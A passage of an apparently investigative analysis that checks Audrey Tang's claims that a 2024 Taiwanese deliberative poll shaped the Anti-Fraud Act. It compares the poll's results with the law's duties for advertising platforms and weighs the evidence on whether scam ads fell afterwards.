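Tang later described a vote in talks and interviews. In one account, Tang said three ideas "survived the final vote", that more than 85% of participants were happy with the bundle, and that the other 15% said they could live with it. In another, from 2025, Tang said "people did vote" on a core package and gave the same percentages. Tang's biographical website lists the three measures: labelling unsigned ads as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses from deepfakes, and slowing down services that do not comply.

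None of the three measures is among the proposals in the ministry's report. The closest proposals are fines for platforms and labels on AI-generated content. However, platforms would pay fines to the state rather than compensate victims, as liability would require, and a label on AI content does not show who paid for an ad. There is therefore no published approval figure for the three measures, separately or together.

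Groups voted on when to change topic and ranked their questions for the experts. On the May 2024 call, Tang mentioned "real-time voting on what to surface", which seems to refer to the ranking. The ministry wrote that online deliberation can end with a vote, but it was describing the method in general and gave no result.

The 85% figure probably comes from the separate questions. Tang used it twice on that call, first for general agreement with the poll's suggestions and later for the share of people happy for the state to have slightly more power. The second use fits the published results, in which 86.2% supported government responsibility and 85.5% supported large fines.

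According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' record of the 17 April meeting with technology companies, Tang presented three points with "overwhelming support": platforms should clearly mark generative AI and cite its sources, suspend users who persistently post deceptive content, and label or watermark AI-generated material. The closest proposals in the questionnaire received 90.1% (for using diverse sources), 86.9% and 89.7% support, respectively. Tang said the ministry had chosen these points for the discussion, and did not mention a vote on them as a package.

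High support for each of these three proposals does not guarantee that as many participants supported all three. If no one objected to more than one, only 66.7% would have agreed with all three. If the objectors were mostly the same people, the figure could be as high as 86.9%. The NYCU team could have calculated the exact figure from the individual answers, but the ministry did not publish one.

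The 14.5% who did not agree with large fines could include both people who chose 5 because they had no strong view and people who chose 0 because they strongly opposed them. The questionnaire, as the ministry described it, also did not ask whether people could live with a proposal they didn't support.

Tang's claim that participants talked about advertising has better support. On 27 March 2024, four days after the event, Tang told a group of Stanford graduate students that participants favoured digital signatures and more oversight of large platforms, "specifically for advertisement or other ways to use money to gain influence". Tang introduced this with "I think", according to the transcript on archive.tw. Tang also told the students that the government was going to require advertisers to use digital signatures, so Tang already had the policy in mind.

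Other evidence supports this. In another conversation, Tang said the Ministry of Digital Affairs had wanted to gauge support for digital signatures on ads, and participants had brought up how a signature system could work without state control. The anonymous digital IDs in the written recommendations fit that description. The ministry's press release after the event also lists, among the outcomes, that platforms should provide reliable verification to stop "false and fraudulent information".

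Scam ads and digital signatures therefore probably came up in at least some of the groups, and people probably liked the idea of checking who was behind an ad. How many people liked it is unknown, because none of the 17 proposals covered it.

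## From the poll to the Anti-Fraud Act, and what the law did

Taiwan already had a law on disclosing who was behind online investment ads when the poll took place. The cabinet had approved the draft eleven months earlier, in April 2023, as an amendment to the Securities Investment Trust and Consulting Act, which governs investment advisers. According to Tseng and Huang, in *Executive Yuan passed draft amendments to "Three Anti-Scam Laws"*, the draft required platforms to name the advertiser and sponsor of every online investment ad and to take down illegal ones they knew about. A platform that failed to do so would be jointly liable to the victims.

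The legislature passed the amendment later that year, adding Article 70-1 to the law. Under enforcement rules from September 2023, a platform had 24 hours to remove a suspected investment scam after the police notified it, the Taipei Times reported. The fine was NT$120,000 per violation, rising to NT$600,000 after the fifth. That month, Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission described a meeting with Meta, Google and the police about how the two companies should change their verification of investment ads.

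The joint liability clause probably survived into the final law. On PDIS, the transcript site of Tang's former office, Tang described a recent amendment that made platforms pay for scams they failed to remove after a warning. In Tang's example, if a victim lost $1 million, Facebook would owe $1 million. The remark was online by May 2024, before the Anti-Fraud Act passed, so Tang was most likely describing the 2023 law.

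That law did not satisfy the regulators. Reuters examined Meta's internal documents and reported, in an article republished by Carrier Management, that Meta asked for more time to comply, got it, and still failed to fix the problem. In 2024 the regulators demanded that large platforms verify all advertisers, whatever they were selling. This explains, without reference to the poll, why the government wanted a wider law.

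### From the poll to the vote

On 17 April 2024, 25 days after the poll, the Ministry of Digital Affairs discussed the results with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the ministry, the meeting was about identifying AI-generated content and submitting language models to its evaluation centre for testing. Meta and OpenAI gave preliminary agreement to the testing. The companies also presented their own tools, such as SynthID, which puts a watermark in AI-generated images.

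The ministry's press release on the meeting says that users who post AI-generated images of people should label them, an idea that later appeared in the Anti-Fraud Act as a rule for ads. The release does not mention fraud or advertising.

The cabinet approved the anti-fraud bill on 9 May, 47 days after the poll. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) reported that platforms could face heavy fines and suspension of their services under the package. Chung reported in *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading* that the legislature passed the bill on 12 July. President Lai Ching-te promulgated it on 31 July.

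Tang has said the ads "were regulated by law only two months after the Alignment Assembly". The final vote came 111 days, or more than three and a half months, after the poll. Two months is about how long the bill spent in the legislature.

In another interview on archive.tw, Tang also counted a "Digital Signature Act in May" among the results. This was an amendment to the Electronic Signatures Act that the legislature passed on 30 April, according to Fan's *The Third Reading of the Draft Amendment to the Electronic Signatures Act*. It clarified the legal status of electronic signatures in general, which helps platforms that want to use them to verify advertisers, but it did not regulate ads.

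### What the Act requires of platforms

The full text of the Anti-Fraud Act is in the Presidential Office Gazette. The Act also covers banks, telecoms companies and criminal sentences, but the articles relevant here apply to large online advertising platforms. The ministry decides which platforms count as large, based on the risk that scammers will use them and whether their monthly visitors exceed 5% of Taiwan's population, or roughly 1.2 million people. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *TMT 2025* that the ministry named Google, Line, Meta and TikTok on 16 September 2024.

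These companies must verify the person who places an ad and the person who pays for it. The Act mentions digital signatures, the method Tang favoured, but allows any equally secure alternative. The Ministry of Digital Affairs later accepted methods including one-time passwords, bank account checks, biometrics and video calls, alongside a copy of an identity document.

Each ad must be labelled as an ad and state who placed it and who funded it. If it contains a deepfake or AI-generated image of a person, it must disclose that too. A scammer who has faked a celebrity's endorsement is unlikely to admit it, so the disclosure rule is more useful as a reason to penalise an ad than as a warning to viewers.

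When a platform learns that an ad is fraudulent, it must remove or restrict the ad, give the police the advertiser's details and suspend the account for a reasonable time. The ministry set the 24-hour limit for acting on an official notice separately from the Act, and the limit applied from 30 November 2024.

A platform becomes jointly liable by breaching these removal and suspension duties. Suppose the police report an ad to Facebook, Facebook leaves it up for a week, and someone deceived by the ad loses NT$1 million on the fifth day. The victim can claim the whole sum from Facebook, the advertiser or the funder. If Facebook had acted in time, the victim would have no claim against Facebook under this article. Failing to verify an advertiser does not by itself create joint liability. In Tang's account of the assembly, platforms would pay for losses from any unsigned ad, which would be a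 much stricter rule.

Ignoring a removal notice carries a fine of NT$500,000 to NT$10 million, or up to NT$100 million (about US$3.4 million) in serious cases. Failing to verify or identify an advertiser carries a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$5 million, or up to NT$25 million in serious cases.

In serious cases where a platform fails to remove ads or suspend accounts, the ministry can also convene a panel of experts and order internet providers to slow the platform's traffic. If the company still doesn't comply, the ministry can order them to block the platform. A foreign company that refuses to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan risks being blocked without having its traffic slowed first. However, the Act let the cabinet decide when these powers would take effect, and in June 2025 the ministry had yet to define a serious violation, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’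 Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*.

Only some of these duties resemble the proposals that participants rated:

| Duty or power in the Act | Closest proposal in the published poll results | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for platforms | Large fines for misusing AI in ways that harm information integrity | Partly: the Act's fines apply whether or not anyone used AI |
| Disclosure of deepfakes in ads | Labels or watermarks on AI-generated content | Closely, though the Act covers only images of people in ads |
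| Suspension of scam advertisers' accounts | Suspension of users who seriously violate the standards | Closely |
| Removal of scam ads after notice | None | The poll covered detection of AI content, but not removal deadlines |
| Advertiser verification | None | No match |
| Joint liability for victims' losses | None | No match |
| Slowing or blocking a platform | Suspension of AI systems that violate the standards | Weakly: an AI system is only one part of a platform |

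More than four-fifths of participants supported fines and labels, so the government could fairly cite the poll in favour of them. It had no such figure for verification or joint liability, the two duties that would cost platforms the most.

### Whether the poll produced the law

Tang's best argument is that public support helped the bill through a divided legislature. No party had a majority after the January 2024 election, so the government needed votes from outside its own party to pass a bill. Large technology companies also had reasons to lobby against it. Tang says the ministry could show legislators a complete package that a cross-section of the public had already discussed and supported, and that legislators passed it without the usual delay.

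Several facts fit this account. The poll came before the cabinet's bill, so its results could have influenced the draft. The ministry's March 2024 list of anti-fraud measures did not include platform advertising, but it was a large part of the bill by May. Tang left office on 20 May, when a new president and cabinet took over, and the bill still passed less than eight weeks later. The ministry could also show legislators that participants had come to trust it more.

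But the bill may not have needed much help, since opposition legislators had little to gain from defending scam ads. Lo, a law professor, wrote that the anti-fraud laws passed "without much debate", which Lo took as a sign of high consensus and of how dissatisfied people were with widespread fraud. In an April 2024 Taipei Times article, published more than three weeks before the cabinet approved its bill, Lo had also called on all parties to regulate platforms, citing British and European law as models.

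The Ministry of Digital Affairs also made a narrower claim than Tang's. In its report on the poll, it wrote that the opinions it had collected from the public and the companies would "correspond to" the cabinet's recently proposed draft bill. It gave two examples, the ban on fraudulent ads and the disclosure of deepfakes. It did not mention advertiser verification or joint liability, or say that participants had proposed any part of the bill.

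A citation of the poll in the bill's explanatory notes or in the legislature's committee records would be much stronger evidence for Tang's account, but Tang doesn't point to one. The promulgated text contains no explanatory notes and does not mention the poll. Chung's and Lo's accounts of the bill's passage don't mention the poll either. In its notes to the later rule on platform size, the ministry names Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 as a model, rather than the poll.

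The poll probably gave the ministry useful evidence of public support, especially for labels and fines. The law is much less likely to have originated with the poll, because verification, rapid removal and joint liability were already in the government's 2023 plans for investment ads. The main change in 2024 was to extend them to other ads.

### What happened to scam ads

The duty to verify and identify advertisers took effect on 1 January 2025. According to the documents Reuters obtained, regilators had told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. The company rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

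This is good evidence that the law changed Meta's behaviour. According to the documents, before the new rules, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth some $342 million a year, broke at least one of the company's own rules on false advertising or banned products. Unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones.

Estimates of the effect on scam ads vary widely. The ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation over the past year had reduced investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%.

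Both could be right, because they measure different things. Meta tested only verification, over a short period. The ministry's percentages cover two types of scam over about a year, during which Taiwan also used its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, ran a portal for public reports and worked with private groups to detect scams. Platforms also had to meet the 24-hour removal limit. If there were initially 100 scam ads and verification stopped 29, everything else would have to stop another 65 to reach 94%, so verification would account for less than a third of the fall.

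The ministry's statement, as Reuters reported it, did not include the number of ads behind the percentages or the starting month. If the starting point was the 30,000 fake celebrity ads a week that the ministry counted in May 2024, a 94% fall would still leave about 1,800 a week.

A regulator can also count only the ads it finds. Reuters reported that Meta realised regulators in Japan were searching its public ad library to check on scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that the library's Japanese users most often searched to find scam ads, ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. This removed real scams, but it also made the search results look cleaner than the platform as a whole. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets. Reuters does not name Taiwan as one of them, and Meta says the practice is not misleading,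 because the deleted ads disappear from its platforms too. Even so, the practice is a reason to want an independent count before relying on a figure of 94% or 96%.

When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often to users in other countries. A company document from March 2025 acknowledged that this shifted harm to those countries. People in Taiwan were still better off, but the fall in scam ads there overstates the worldwide reduction.

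The fines were small compared with the threat. In 2025, Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations. The first penalty, in May, was for two Facebook ads that did not identify who placed and paid for them. Winkler Partners put that penalty at NT$1 million in total. An English press release from the Ministry of Digital Affairs gives NT$50,000 for each ad, but this is probably a misprint, because the legal minimum is NT$200,000.

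### Whether the problem is "all but solved"

Tang has said that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025 and that the problem is "all but solved in Taiwan". The percentage closely matches the ministry's figures, but the ministry counted investment scams and impersonation whether or not they used deepfakes. The government's actions also suggest that the problem is further from solved than Tang says.

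In July 2025 the ministry announced that it would bring Threads, Meta's text-based social network, under the Act from 15 September because of the risk of fraudulent ads there. On 30 December the legislature amended the Act again. Chen and Lin (2025), in *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties*, report that the amendment lowered the threshold for the heavier sentences from NT$5 million to NT$1 million and gave the authorities a way to have suspicious accounts flagged and transactions suspended. Legislators also passed a resolution urging the ministry to supervise advertising platforms more closely. They were responding to fraud in general, much of which does not involve deepfakes, but they evidently thought that platforms still needed to do more.

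The Ministry of Digital Affairs' latest figures, published in September 2026, show that scammers were still trying to run ads in Taiwan. Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads there between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, an average of nearly 90,000 a week. TikTok removed 45,063 after reports from the authorities in the six months to March 2026. The ministry also described scammers who mass-produced material with AI, impersonated people and kept changing accounts to avoid detection.

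Removal figures cannot show whether users see fewer scams, though. They rise when scammers place more ads or when platforms get better at catching them. Meta's total also includes the ten months before verification became compulsory, and most of the removals could have come in those months. A monthly count of how many scam ads people saw, before and after January 2025, would be far more informative.

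Verification also has limits. A commentator in the Taipei Times warned in February 2025 that scammers could keep advertising through overseas and shell companies, whose owners are hard for Taiwan's police to trace. A platform can confirm that such a company exists without learning who controls it.

The amount people lose matters more than the number of ads. Taiwanese victims reported losing more than NT$8.8 billion in 37,823 fraud cases in 2023, up from NT$4.25 billion in 23,054 cases in 2020, according to police figures in the Taipei Times. These totals predate the Act and include frauds that never involved an ad. If losses stayed high while scam ads became rare, the most likely explanation would be that scammers were reaching victims in other ways, such as private messages and group chats.
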